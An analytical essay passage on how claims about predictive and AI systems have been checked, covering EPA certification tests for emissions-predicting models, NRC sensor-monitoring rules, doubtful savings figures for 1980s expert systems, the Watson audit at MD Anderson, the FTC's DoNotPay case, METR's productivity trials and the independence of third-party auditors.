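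1. The plant's owner finishes training the model, lists its inputs (normally at least three) and states the range of each input within which the model is valid. The EPA calls these ranges the operating envelope.
2. Testers sample the chimney gas by an approved reference method while the model runs. Each run lasts at least 21 minutes.
3. They repeat this at low load (no more than half the maximum), at medium load and at high load (at least 80% of the maximum). A model that only reports when emissions exceed a limit needs nine runs, three at each load. A model that shows continual compliance with a limit needs 27, nine at each load.
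4. They calculate a figure called relative accuracy and compare it with a pass limit.
5. For continual compliance, they also test the model for bias, excessive variance and poor correlation.

The formula in the fourth step is

relative accuracy = (|d| + t × s ÷ √n) ÷ R

Here d is the average difference between the reference method and the model, s is the standard deviation of the differences, n is the number of runs and R is the average of the reference measurements. The value of t, from a table, is 2.306 for nine runs. The term t × s ÷ √n, the confidence coefficient, allows for the chance that a few runs happened to make the model look better than it is. Despite its name, relative accuracy measures error, so a lower figure is better. The limit is 10% when the model reads above 100 parts per million (ppm) and 20% between 10 and 100 ppm. Below 10 ppm, the average difference must not exceed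 2 ppm.

The following invented readings could come from the nine medium-load runs of a 27-run test, in ppm of nitrogen oxides:

| Run | Reference method | Model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 138 | 2 |
| 2 | 152 | 147 | 5 |
| 3 | 160 | 150 | 10 |
| 4 | 146 | 142 | 4 |
| 5 | 165 | 154 | 11 |
| 6 | 143 | 142 | 1 |
| 7 | 155 | 148 | 7 |
| 8 | 148 | 143 | 5 |
| 9 | 159 | 150 | 9 |
| Average | 152 | 146 | 6 |

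The standard deviation of the differences is 3.5, so the confidence coefficient is 2.306 × 3.5 ÷ 3, or 2.69. Relative accuracy is (6 + 2.69) ÷ 152, or 5.7%, and the model passes. With the same average difference of 6 ppm but a standard deviation of 12, relative accuracy would be just over 10% and the model would fail. A model can therefore fail because its errors are erratic as well as because they are large.

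The bias test compares the average difference, 6, with the confidence coefficient, 2.69. Because the average difference is larger, chance is unlikely to explain why the model reads low, and the owner has to multiply all the model's future readings by 1 + 6 ÷ 146, or about 1.04. If testers subtract the model's reading from the reference, as in the table, a model that reads too high gives a negative average and needs no correction. The test therefore doesn't prevent over-reporting, though it does protect the public from under-reporting.

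The variance test divides the variance of the model's readings by that of the reference measurements. The result here is 0.36, far below the limit of about 3.4 for nine runs. The correlation test pools the runs from all three loads and requires a coefficient of at least 0.8. The coefficient for these nine runs alone is 0.99. The model read low every time, but correlation does not detect a steady bias.

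Correlation is still worth testing, because a useless model can pass the other tests. If the software froze and displayed 146 ppm throughout the nine runs, the average difference would still be 6 ppm, the standard deviation would rise to 8.4 ppm, and the relative accuracy would be 8.2%, which passes. The variance test would give zero and also pass. Only the correlation test would show that the output did not depend on the boiler.

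### Daily, quarterly and yearly checks

After the first test, the owner must check every sensor at least daily. Each quarter, testers compare the model with at least three half-hour measurements, usually from a cheaper portable analyser. Once a year they replace the quarterly check with at least nine runs of the full reference method. If the model passes everything for a year, including the next yearly test, the owner can do a single mid-year check instead of the quarterly ones until the model fails. The model must be recertified after a failure, or after a change that could significantly affect emissions, such as new emission controls or an ageing turbine. EPA allows 60 operating days or 180 calendar days for this, whichever ends first.

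EPA's *Performance Specification 16 for Predictive Emissions Monitoring Systems* (2009) answered comments on its draft. Three commenters wanted to drop the quarterly checks, and one of them argued that the models were inherently reliable. The EPA replied that nobody had presented data to support that claim and that a model's performance depends on things that change over time.

The EPA was right to insist on measuring the gas, because a burner wears out while the network's weights stay fixed after training. If the wear changes the emissions without changing the temperatures and flows, the sensors will all agree with one another but the estimate will be wrong. The example plan for the chemical furnace did not account for this when it stated that sensor validation ensured the model's accuracy "at all times". The plan also included a quarterly software check, in which staff fed the model a set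 of known inputs and compared the output with its earlier answer. This check, which is verification in O'Keefe and O'Leary's terms, can reveal a corrupted program, but a model that no longer fits its furnace would pass.

Other commenters objected that the EPA was holding models to 10% when the corresponding limit for gas analysers was 20%. The EPA replied that the analysers' limit dated from the 1970s, and that an "overwhelming majority" of the installed models for which it had data could meet 10% repeatedly. This is some of the best evidence for the companies' claim, because it comes from repeated physical tests at working plants. But the rule does not give the number of models that fell short, and owners had probably removed some of the worst ones before the EPA collected its data.

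Individual plants report similar results. *Predictive Emissions Monitoring System (PEMS) for a Paper Mill Power Boiler* (1997) reports that a mill in Evadale, Texas, installed a neural-network model in October 1995, and that the model had passed four tests by 1997. *NOX Predictive Emissions Monitoring System at a TMP Mill* (2000) describes another mill, which removed its gas analyser after the EPA certified a model. Pollution Online (2003) reported that Pavilion's software at an Alabama mill had met the stricter acid-rain rules and that there had been more than 200 installations since 1993. Reports like these favour successes, since a plant has little reason to publish a paper about a model that failed. But predictive monitoring was still in use in May 2025, when the EPA approved changes to the arrangements for eight generating units at the T H Wharton plant (EPA, *Responses to 40 CFR Part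 75 Petitions*, 2025).

The tests apply to any kind of model, and a simpler method may do as well as a neural network. *Indirect NOx Emission Monitoring in Natural Gas Fired Boilers* compared linear regression with a neural network and two other nonlinear methods on two municipal boilers. Linear regression gave the best estimates, with errors below 3%. Two similar boilers are a small sample, and emissions from other equipment may be harder to predict.

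### What the tests can miss

If each lasts only the minimum time, the nine long runs and three quarterly checks in a year add up to less than eight hours of measurement. The owner arranges the tests, usually pays for them and can prepare the plant beforehand. A fault that begins soon after one check may affect the reported emissions for months before the next one, unless it also disturbs the sensor readings.

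The yearly test also covers less than the first one. EPA requires it only at the plant's normal load and without the tests for bias, variance and correlation, so the frozen display in the example above would pass. Staff would presumably notice a number that never moved, but they might miss a model that had become too insensitive to changes in the boiler.

The EPA does not accept a model's estimates as evidence of compliance when any input is outside its stated range. But the ranges apply to each input separately. A boiler might run at low load with an unusually high air flow, and both inputs could be within their ranges even if the training data never included that combination. Pavilion's software addressed part of this problem by raising an alarm when it did not recognise the overall pattern of readings.

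Sensor checks also work better for some instruments than for others. Rosbo (2026) studied statistical methods for finding faulty sensors behind emission calculations. One method detected a temperature error when it reached about 3.5 times the normal measurement uncertainty. A fuel flow error had to reach about 11 times the uncertainty, although fuel flow has the largest effect on the calculated emissions. Even when the method detected a fault, it often identified the wrong sensor as faulty.

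The pass limit can be generous for plants with low emissions. If measured emissions average less than half the legal limit, testers divide the sum of the average difference and the confidence coefficient by the legal limit instead of the measured average. Suppose the legal limit is 100 ppm, the chimney averages 40 ppm, and that sum is 15 ppm. The sum is 37.5% of the measured average, but the official figure is 15% and the model passes. This is reasonable if the only question is whether the plant obeys its limit, but it would be a poor basis for calculating the plant's yearly emissions.

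### Checking the sensors in nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers proposed similar models for checking the sensors themselves. Some sensors trigger an automatic shutdown when a pressure, level or flow reaches a set value. Technicians traditionally calibrate them by hand whenever the plant stops to refuel. *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment*, a 2006 report that University of Tennessee engineers wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, put the cost at $900 to $2,000 per calibration. Fewer than 5% of the sensors needed correction.

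On-line monitoring compares each sensor's reading with an estimate of the correct reading. Technicians leave the sensor alone if the difference is small and calibrate it at the next refuelling if the difference is larger. If the difference exceeds a further limit, the plant must treat the sensor as inoperable.

The simplest estimate is the average reading of several sensors that measure the same thing. If one of four sensors drifts upwards by 4 units, the average rises by 1, so that sensor appears 3 units too high and the others 1 unit too low. If all four drift upwards by 4 units, they still agree, so comparing them doesn't reveal the drift. This happened at the Millstone 3 plant in Connecticut in 1987, when oil leaked from a group of pressure sensors and they all drifted in the same direction.

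A neural network can estimate a reading from different kinds of sensors, which are less likely to drift together. The University of Tennessee developed a version in which the network receives a set of readings and has to reproduce them. A narrow middle layer prevents it from copying them directly, so it has to rely on how the readings normally relate to one another. When one sensor drifts, its reading no longer fits the others, and the network's estimate differs from it. *On-Line Monitoring of Instrument Channel Performance in Nuclear Power Plant Using PEANO* describes another system based on artificial intelligence, which Norway's Institute for Energy Technology developed between 1995 and 2000.

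### The NRC's conditions of 2000

In 1998 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation for electricity companies, asked the NRC to accept on-line monitoring in general. Plants would still calibrate at least one sensor in each group at every refuelling, but any one sensor could go up to eight years without calibration. A plant that refuelled every 18 months would calibrate each sensor in a group of four every six years.

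The NRC's staff objected that the estimates were less accurate than the instruments technicians used for calibration, and that nobody could trace the estimates to national measurement standards. The staff also warned that technicians would inspect the sensors less often and might miss visible damage. The most fundamental objection was that a plant normally runs at a steady pressure but has to shut down at a different one, where a sensor that is accurate in normal operation can be wrong. An emission model checked only at normal load has the same weakness, but an error in a nuclear sensor could delay an emergency shutdown.

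EPRI replied that monitoring would check sensors much more often than calibration did, and that the yearly or 18-monthly calibration of at least one sensor would keep a link to national standards. In July 2000 the NRC accepted the general idea and set 14 conditions for any plant that wanted to calibrate less often. Under the main ones, as NRC summarises them, a plant had to

- calculate the uncertainty in the estimates and allow for it when setting the limits for action;
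- show with high statistical confidence that an accepted sensor had drifted no further than the plant's safety calculations assumed;
- distinguish a drifting sensor from a real change in the reactor;
- exclude sensors that always work near the top or bottom of their range, unless it could justify including them;
- test the whole system with signals of known accuracy before each scheduled use.

The NRC did not review or endorse any particular algorithm. It concluded that the estimates were less accurate than a calibration but accurate enough to judge whether a sensor was working. It also thought monitoring gave greater assurance over a whole operating period. This seems right, since without monitoring, a sensor failure a week after a manual calibration could go unnoticed until the next refuelling.

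The methods in the 2006 review assumed that their training data was free of errors and covered all future operating conditions, and the review said researchers still had to verify such assumptions. It also said that a plant with an 18-month allowance for drift that runs the comparison every three months should use only 15/18 of the allowance as its limit, to leave room for the sensor to drift before the next comparison. The EPA's emission test has no equivalent margin, so a model that passes at 9.9% may exceed the limit the following week.

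### Which methods the plants adopted

By 2005 seven US nuclear plants were trying on-line monitoring. Most used software that compares new readings with stored examples of normal operation, a statistical method rather than a neural network. At the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, such software detected a failed temperature sensor and a failing pump seal. But the plants still needed licence changes before they could calibrate sensors less often, and Palo Verde's owner had not decided whether the savings would justify applying.

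France moved faster, and by the time of the 2006 review its national electricity company had introduced monitoring at all 54 of its nuclear units with the regulator's approval, using a form of averaging. In Britain, EPRI reported that British Energy hoped to extend monitoring to nearly 2,500 sensors. Experience abroad showed that sensors could stay accurate beyond the usual calibration interval, according to *A Review of Sensor Calibration Monitoring for Calibration Interval Extension*, from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory.

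The method that finally reached US licences also uses averages. Analysis and Measurement Services (AMS), a Tennessee company, submitted it to the NRC in 2020 for use on pressure, level and flow sensors. *Draft Safety Evaluation by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* noted that the method could detect 31 of 35 known types of sensor failure. The other four involved blocked holes or changes in the fluid inside the sensor, which ordinary calibration programmes do not test for either. NRC staff worried that sensors might all drift together, as at Millstone, and asked AMS for evidence from past plant data. The method limits how long a group of sensors can operate without a physical calibration of at least one of them.

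The NRC approved the method in August 2021. According to AMS, it was first used at Vogtle 1 and 2 in Georgia, more than 20 years after the NRC had accepted the general idea. In a later, undated count, AMS listed approvals for six reactor units and applications for 11 more.

The 2006 review had suggested that regulators might prefer averaging because it is easier to understand. That may help explain why averaging succeeded, but the NRC had left the choice of algorithm to the plants, so the success of averaging is not evidence that neural networks failed a test. Emission models were also easier to approve because testers could measure the chimney gas directly at several loads, whereas nobody can routinely bring a working reactor to its emergency shutdown pressure to check a sensor's reading there.

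## Claims of money saved, and systems that fell out of use

The money a system saved is the difference between what a company spent with it and what the company would have spent without it, and the second amount is always an estimate. Savings were among the most repeated claims for expert systems, but few people checked them. Sviokla (1989), in *A Field-Based Investigation into the Effect of Expert System Use*, noted that hardly any research had measured how these systems affected the firms that used them. Clarke (1989) found no clear framework for judging in advance whether a system would be worth the money.

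Sviokla studied MUDMAN, which helped engineers manage the fluid, or "mud", that oil drillers pump down a well. Baroid, an oil services firm, charged customers $350 a day for it, the same as for a human mud engineer. A rig could cost up to $500,000 a day, so preventing a single hour's stoppage could pay for almost two months of MUDMAN. However, any stoppages it prevented could not be observed. Comparing Baroid's accounts before and after MUDMAN would also have shown little about its effect, because the oil market collapsed and the company lost about half its employees between 1981 and 1985. Sviokla instead examined changes in how the firm handled information, and compared managers' recollections with documents because he considered such recollections often unreliable.

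### Digital's 25 and 40 million dollars

Two figures circulate for the savings from XCON, Digital's configuration program. Time's late-1980s article *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported $25 million a year. Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* gives an estimated $40 million a year by 1986, and web pages such as *The AI That Saved a Company $40 Million a Year* repeat that figure. None of these sources says who estimated the savings or how.

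Both figures probably came from Digital, since outsiders could not have known its costs. A likely source for the larger one is *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, in which the company's specialists looked back on a decade of work on XCON and related programs. One of those programs, XSEL, helped sales staff draw up the orders that XCON then configured. If the $40 million covers the related programs too, the two figures may not conflict.

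The usual explanation for the savings is that Digital gave away fewer parts to correct its technicians' mistakes, assembled computers faster and had more satisfied customers. A rough calculation suggests that these effects would have to account for most of the money. The reported total of 80,000 orders by 1986 averages about 11,400 a year since 1980. At that volume, savings of $25 million a year come to about $2,200 per order, or $1,100 if Digital handled twice the average number of orders in 1986. Even a full day of a specialist's time, at a generous $50 an hour, would have cost only $400. The estimate therefore depends mainly on how many mistakes and delays XCON prevented, which the acceptance test had not measured.

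The saving also depends on what Digital would have done without XCON. According to Polit, technical editors used to check the orders, which caused a bottleneck, and many attempts to automate the work had failed. Digital therefore probably could not have bought an ordinary program to do it in 1979. It could have hired more editors or sold fewer combinations of parts, and each alternative would give a different saving.

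It is also unclear from the published figures whether anyone subtracted XCON's costs. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Digital's staff needed about a year, and much help from Carnegie Mellon, to learn to maintain XCON. The company later trained new specialists with a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. According to the web page that gives the $40 million figure, McDermott said XCON saved more in a year than it had cost over its lifetime. That would mean XCON saved Digital money overall, but only if the estimate of savings was sound.

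XCON was probably worth having. Digital kept extending it and made it part of its manufacturing process, which would be odd if the program lost money. Even a sceptic who had helped move XCON to Digital called it "quite useful". In a comment on Software Memories' *AI memories*, a software analyst's recollections, this person described hours of debugging whenever McDermott added rules and said that conventional code handled some of the hardest parts of the job. This evidence supports a claim that XCON saved money, but it isn't enough to establish whether the amount was $5 million or $40 million.

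An even larger claim had less support. The analyst recalled a United Airlines employee telling a small conference in 1984 that an in-house pricing system was bringing in more than $100 million a year. The analyst assumed the employee had misspoken, though others present thought he was serious. United did not let anyone discuss the subject in public again for a long time.

### Du Pont's return on small systems

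*The Rise of the Expert Company*, a 1988 book by Edward Feigenbaum, Pamela McCorduck and Penny Nii, described expert systems at more than 20 companies and reported savings for most of them. Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, had ties to two firms that sold tools for building such systems. A short 1988 review in the *Los Angeles Times* accepted that the technology was dramatically changing how some large corporations worked, but reviewers in the field were more divided.

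*Book Reviews*, which printed four of their opinions together, quotes figures from the chapter on the chemical company Du Pont. An executive said that 70 systems in routine use had returned seven times their cost on average. A typical system took one person a month to build and saved $100,000 a year. These two statements fit together, because they imply a cost of about $14,000 per system if the return is for one year. But another of the four reviews reports that Du Pont had more than 200 systems and an estimated return of some $10 million over four years. How well that fits the $100,000 depends on how long the systems had been running:

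| Assumption about Du Pont's 200 systems | Years of use, all systems combined | Return per system per year |
|---|---|---|
| All in use for the full four years | 800 | $12,500 |
| Number in use rose steadily from zero to 200 | 400 | $25,000 |
| In use for six months on average | 100 | $100,000 |

The last row is possible because Du Pont was adding systems quickly, and it told Time that it expected to have 2,000 by 1990. But if that row is right, the yearly saving was largely a projection from a few months of use. If most of the systems were older, the typical saving was much less than $100,000. If the $10 million was net of building costs, these figures would change somewhat, but the gap between the rows would remain.

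The figure changed further as people repeated it. Russell and Norvig's textbook gives Du Pont's estimated savings as $10 million a year, four times the average rate in the review. The textbook may have used a later estimate, or someone may have left out the words "over four years".

None of these figures includes a comparison with an alternative. One reviewer asked whether programmers could easily have written the systems as ordinary algorithms. If so, Du Pont would have saved about as much without expert systems, and the credit would go to the decision to automate the task. The savings would still be real for Du Pont, but their source matters to a company deciding which technology to buy.

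### Lists made up of successes

The book reported no failures. According to the reviewer who quoted the Du Pont executive, Feigenbaum told a newspaper that the authors had wanted to include some but could find none. This reviewer thought companies preferred to talk about their successes, and added that his own employer, which appeared in the book, had built prototypes that it never put to profitable use. The reviewer who asked about ordinary algorithms said there were many demonstration programs, perhaps 50, for every system doing real work. The most favourable reviewer thought the cases established a measurable effect on business. They may do so for the companies in the book, but a manager cannot use them to judge how likely a new project is to succeed.

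To calculate a success rate, a manager needs to know the number of attempts. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* searched publications and found records of 440 systems in use, many of which had cut tasks from days to hours or less. The list would look the same whether companies had started 500 projects, for a success rate of 88%, or 22,000, for a success rate of 2%.

A list of this kind also goes out of date without anyone correcting it. Announcing a new system may impress a company's customers and help the careers of the people who built it. If staff stop using the system three years later, nobody has to tell the journal that described it. The article was accurate when it appeared, so the journal has nothing to retract, and later authors go on citing it. Someone has to contact the owners to find out what happened to the system.

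### Gill's telephone survey

Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, started from a 1987 catalogue of commercial expert systems, located an important subset of them by telephone and collected detailed information on each. The study's main strength is that its starting list was compiled before anyone knew how the systems would fare. Between 1987 and 1992, most of the systems he traced fell into disuse or their owners abandoned them, while about a third continued to thrive.

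If a third of the systems survived after five years and the rate of loss was constant, about 20% of the remaining systems fell out of use each year, and half were gone after a little more than three years. Suppose a company has many systems that each save $100,000 a year. If they all last five years, each saves $500,000. At Gill's rate of loss, the average is about $300,000. Du Pont's systems may have lasted for more or less time than those in the catalogue, but a forecast of savings based only on systems in current use leaves out this loss.

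The survival rate for expert systems in general was probably lower than a third, because the catalogue covered commercial applications and so probably missed many projects that failed before reaching use. Systems are also harder to trace after the people who ran them have left. If Gill had found 80 of every 100 systems and the other 20 had all fallen out of use, the survival rate for the whole catalogue would have been about 27%.

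Gill's other main finding was that most of the short-lived systems had not failed technically or economically. The most important causes of long-term disuse appeared to be managerial:

- users did not accept the system;
- the company could not keep its developers;
- the move from development to maintenance went badly;
- the organisation's priorities changed.

### How far to trust the owners' reasons

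The survey relied on what owners said about their own systems. Their answers are more trustworthy on whether a system was still in use than on why it had been dropped. Use is a simple fact, and owners had little to gain by admitting they had dropped a system. The reasons are matters of judgment, and people had to recall them up to five years later. A developer might blame management for losing interest rather than admit that the rules were poor, and a manager might say that priorities had changed rather than admit that the company had wasted its money. Where the developers had left, the person answering the telephone may not have known the reason.

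The survey's finding that systems had met their economic objectives also cannot confirm a company's estimate of its savings unless someone had measured those savings against an alternative. Without that measurement, a system's owner could only repeat the company's estimate.

Managerial and technical causes also overlap. Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2002), in *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years*, described eight systems that they had helped to build at Nokia. One, CabCon, designed cables. Its rules could not produce enough different kinds of cable, and users found its designs clumsy to correct because it had no graphical interface. It never got beyond limited, mainly experimental use. Users had rejected it for technical reasons, which a telephone survey could record as a lack of user acceptance. Another system, RFT, helped to design radio circuits. Its prototype was fairly easy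 to build, but keeping its design rules up to date became a problem. Part of the trouble was that an engineer's changing knowledge was difficult to put into rules, though an owner might call it a poor transition to maintenance.

A third Nokia system, DXCON, fits Gill's explanation better. It configured telephone exchanges and handled several hundred deliveries from 1990. One of its main problems was that some operations took half an hour, but people kept using it. Nokia stopped using it when its business in fixed exchanges declined.

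Other studies that Nurminen and colleagues summarise give mixed support to the managerial explanation. One study of 130 expert systems at Du Pont found no evidence that managers' backing contributed to success. Most of those systems were very small and had a single developer, so they may not have needed much backing. Another study found that poor project control and too little money for maintenance contributed to failure. Gill's survey is good evidence that most early systems did not last and that many of them had worked, but it is weaker evidence that technical problems were unimportant.

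### A market forecast that missed by a factor of ten

Forecasts for the industry were easier to check than its customers' savings. Gill noted that one forecast had predicted a $4 billion market and that the actual market was an order of magnitude smaller, which implies very roughly $400 million.

Shorter-term forecasts were also wrong. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), a trade newsletter, compared its own projections for 1989 with its estimates of vendors' U.S. sales. The tools in the table are software packages for building expert systems.

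| Tools | Sales in 1988 | Projected for 1989 | Estimated for 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-sized (PCs and workstations) | 3,500 | 7,000 | 4,500 |
| Mainframe | 175 | 400 | 237 |
| Revenue from mainframe tools | $11 million | $25 million | $22 million |

Vendors sold 41% fewer mainframe tools than the newsletter had projected, but revenue was only 12% below the projection because they earned much more per tool than expected. A vendor could truthfully have said that mainframe revenue doubled in 1989.

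The estimates may be too high. Cutter Information Corp. called its method "less than scientific" and said its past estimates had usually been too high. It got most of its data from vendors, and many who had cooperated before were now reluctant. The newsletter attributed this partly to some of them having had a bad year. If firms with poor sales were less likely to answer, the survey underrepresented them, much as a list of successes leaves out failures.

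At the 2018 meeting recorded in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), a moderator said that the companies selling expert-system technology had generally not survived. This, like PAPNET's bankruptcy, is weak evidence of whether the products worked. In early 1990 Cutter Information Corp. wrote that users were growing steadily more confident even though several vendors had closed. It estimated that several hundred medium-sized to large systems and several thousand smaller ones were in use in the United States.

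### The case for the survivors

A third of the systems in Gill's survey still thrived in 1992, despite five years of changes in staff and computers. Some lasted much longer. Nokia's NICAD, which engineers used to design industrial boilers, began in 1986. An independent company took it over in 1989 and was still selling a version in 2002. Designing a new boiler plant could take more than 30 person-years, so even a small improvement might have been valuable.

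A program could stay in use even when its expert-system component was dropped or little used. Five of the eight Nokia programs were still in some form of use in 2002, although Nurminen and colleagues were unsure about two of the five. RFT's graphical interface lasted, but its automated design rules fell out of use. Users of a project-planning program had an automatic scheduler but mostly arranged tasks by hand. Counting either program as a surviving expert system would attribute the interface's success to the rules.

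The best argument for the early systems is that even a short-lived system can be profitable. By Du Pont's figures, a $14,000 system that saved $100,000 a year paid for itself in under two months. If it saved only $25,000 a year, it would have taken about seven months. A company could drop such a system after two or three years and still have made a good investment. This argument works for small, cheap programs, but much less well for large ones that need a permanent maintenance team.

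Small programs were common. In Britain, d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found that working systems were relatively simple, and thought this might help correct executives' misconceptions about the technology. *The use of expert systems in business transformation* describes a British survey that likewise found many expert systems in routine roles, but very little use of the technology overall. The evidence better supports the modest claim that some companies found cheap and useful applications than the book's promise of a new kind of company.

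### Watson at MD Anderson

Few later projects left better records. One that did was the Oncology Expert Advisor, which the MD Anderson Cancer Center, a public hospital in Houston, began working on with IBM in 2012. It was meant to recommend cancer treatments, and it used Watson, IBM's system for analysing text and answering questions. The audit office of the University of Texas System, which MD Anderson belongs to, reviewed the project in 2016.

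The auditors found that the hospital had paid outside firms about $62 million, including about $39 million to IBM. The project's leaders had bypassed normal purchasing procedures, and some fees were just below the amount that required approval from the university's governing board. The hospital had tested the program in pilots but was not using it to treat patients. It had moved to a new electronic records system, and nobody had updated the program to work with it.

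The auditors said they were giving no opinion on the program's scientific basis or abilities. IBM said the project had been a success and that the hospital could probably have put the program into use. The review therefore establishes how much the hospital spent and that the program was not in clinical use, but not how good its advice was. The case resembles the managerial failures Gill described, except that auditors could examine contracts and invoices. A private company could have ended the same project without publishing anything.

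### The "robot lawyer"

A regulator can also demand the evidence behind a claim. DoNotPay, a US company, sold subscriptions to an online service it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, charged it with deceiving customers. The company had said people could use the service to sue for assault without a lawyer. It also offered to check a small business's website for legal violations that might cost $125,000 in legal fees.

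According to the FTC's complaint, DoNotPay had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer, and had not hired lawyers to assess the quality of its output. The FTC also alleged that the website check did not work. DoNotPay settled without admitting liability. The final order of February 2025 required it to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers and stop claiming that its service performed like a real lawyer unless it had evidence.

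The FTC alleged that the company had no adequate basis for the comparison it advertised, which did not require measuring how often the robot lawyer was wrong. Few of the savings claims of the 1980s would have been easy to defend against a similar demand for evidence, although some may have been true. Because the FTC's case was settled, no court tested its allegations, and the facts are less certain than they would be after a trial.

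### METR's trials of programmers' speed

Withholding a system at random is the most direct way to find out what would have happened without it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, did this with AI tools for programmers in the first half of 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

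The developers expected AI to cut their time on tasks by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). Work that would have taken an hour without AI therefore took about 71 minutes, but the developers thought it had taken 48. The result applies to experts working on large, familiar projects with the tools of early 2025, and other programmers may well have worked faster with AI even then.

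The gap between believed and measured benefits matters for older claims too. *Expert Systems in Production and Operations Management* reports what 74 knowledge engineers, the people who built expert systems, thought of the benefits at their own organisations. METR's developers had no product to defend and had just done the work themselves, yet their average estimate of the effect was in the wrong direction.

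METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and published early results in February 2026. Developers who had also taken part in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger, because the trial had become biased against AI. Some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without it. AI would probably have helped most on those tasks. METR concluded that the data gave only weak evidence of the size of the speed-up and began redesigning the experiment.

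## How audits fail

The auditors of MD Anderson's Watson project said clearly that they were not judging the program itself. Other audits are easier to misread, and a reader may believe something the auditor never checked, or something the auditor had a financial reason to write.

### Independence, scope, criterion and consequence

How much an audit's finding is worth depends on four properties:

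- Independence means that the auditor's fee, future work and freedom to publish do not depend on the finding.
- Scope is the set of systems, uses, dates and evidence that the auditor examined. The finding applies to nothing outside it.
- The criterion is the rule, fixed before the audit, that turns the evidence into a pass or a fail. It needs a measure, a threshold and a statement of which data count.
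- Consequence is what has to happen after a bad finding, or when no audit appears, and who can enforce it.

A third-party auditor may not be independent, because it may lose income if the company dislikes its report and hires someone else next year. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) describes past cases in which auditors were compromised because the audited company chose, paid or employed them. It also mentions auditors who struggled to get access and others who had only vague standards to apply.

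### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on independence comes from industrial pollution, where a second person can go back and measure the same thing. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who reported on their emissions. An auditor who reported many violations could expect to lose customers. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year field experiment that compared this arrangement with a reformed one. The reform had three main parts:

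1. The organisers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not shop for a lenient one.
2. A central fund paid the auditors, so a plant could not withhold the fee.
3. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements, so an auditor who invented a reading risked discovery.

The researchers found the usual system "largely corrupted". Auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal standard, although the true emissions were typically higher. Careless measurement would produce errors in both directions and at all levels, so a cluster just under the limit suggests that the auditors decided on the result before measuring. But plants that kept their emissions just within the law would produce the same cluster, so only new measurements could tell the two apart.

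Under the reform, auditors reported more truthfully and falsely passed a much smaller share of plants. The plants also reduced their pollution. Both groups faced the same legal standard, so the reduction was probably because a false pass had become harder to get and some plants found it cheaper to clean up than to risk a penalty. The effect would probably have been smaller if nobody had acted on the audit reports.

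Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. A regulator that wants to copy the reform cheaply therefore cannot tell from it which parts to leave out. If most of the improvement came from the repeat measurements, the regulator could let plants go on choosing their auditors and spend its money on re-checking a sample. If most of it came from central payment, the regulator could save the cost of the re-checks. Testing every combination of three changes would take eight groups of plants instead of two, each large enough to give a clear result.

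The full package costs more to run than the old system. Someone has to collect the fees, assign the auditors and pay for the second measurements. If a regulator re-checks one audit in five at the same price as the original, the cost of measurement rises by 20%. Random assignment also means that a plant with unusual equipment may get an auditor who has never seen anything similar. That would be a bigger problem for AI, because there are fewer auditors to assign. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) reports that Rumman Chowdhury, then Twitter's director of machine learning ethics, counted only 10 to 20 reputable auditing firms.

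Under the reform, a plant can still try to bribe the auditor it is assigned. Re-checks also work less well for software than for chimney gas, because many software audits end in a judgment that a second auditor could honestly dispute.

### What the HireVue audit examined

HireVue, a US company, sells software for interviewing job candidates by video. In 2020 it hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy led by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, to look for bias in one of its products. According to ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), candidates answered questions on camera and played games, and algorithms scored them on eight qualities, such as adaptability and problem solving. In the case ORCAA audited, the highest-ranked candidates went on to an interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a person reviewed the rest.

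ORCAA read HireVue's documents, then interviewed people with a stake in the product, including HireVue staff, a customer, and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. It sorted their concerns by seriousness and worked out with HireVue how to address them. Its main conclusion was that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

The audit had a fairly clear criterion for differences between groups. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a group's pass rate may indicate discrimination if it is less than 80% of the highest group's. In ORCAA's example, 75% of men and 70% of women pass, which gives a ratio of 0.93. HireVue was already running this test on its own models. ORCAA's report described the procedure but did not include pass rates for any group, so readers cannot check the result.

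The audit did lead to at least one change. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a person to score because they contained too little speech or sound. An analysis prompted by the audit showed that this happened more often to some ethnic groups than others, largely because of very short answers such as "I don't know". HireVue then let the algorithm score short answers, which closed the gap but did not show that the algorithm scores them fairly. HireVue said it had confirmed that its training data contained enough short answers, and ORCAA accepted the company's word on which fixes it had made.

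ORCAA called its work "not a comprehensive audit". It left out the custom assessments that HireVue builds for individual clients to predict results such as sales. It considered whether the scores matched those that trained reviewers or psychometric tests would have given. As in the MYCIN studies, this is agreement with experts, which does not establish that high scorers do the job well.

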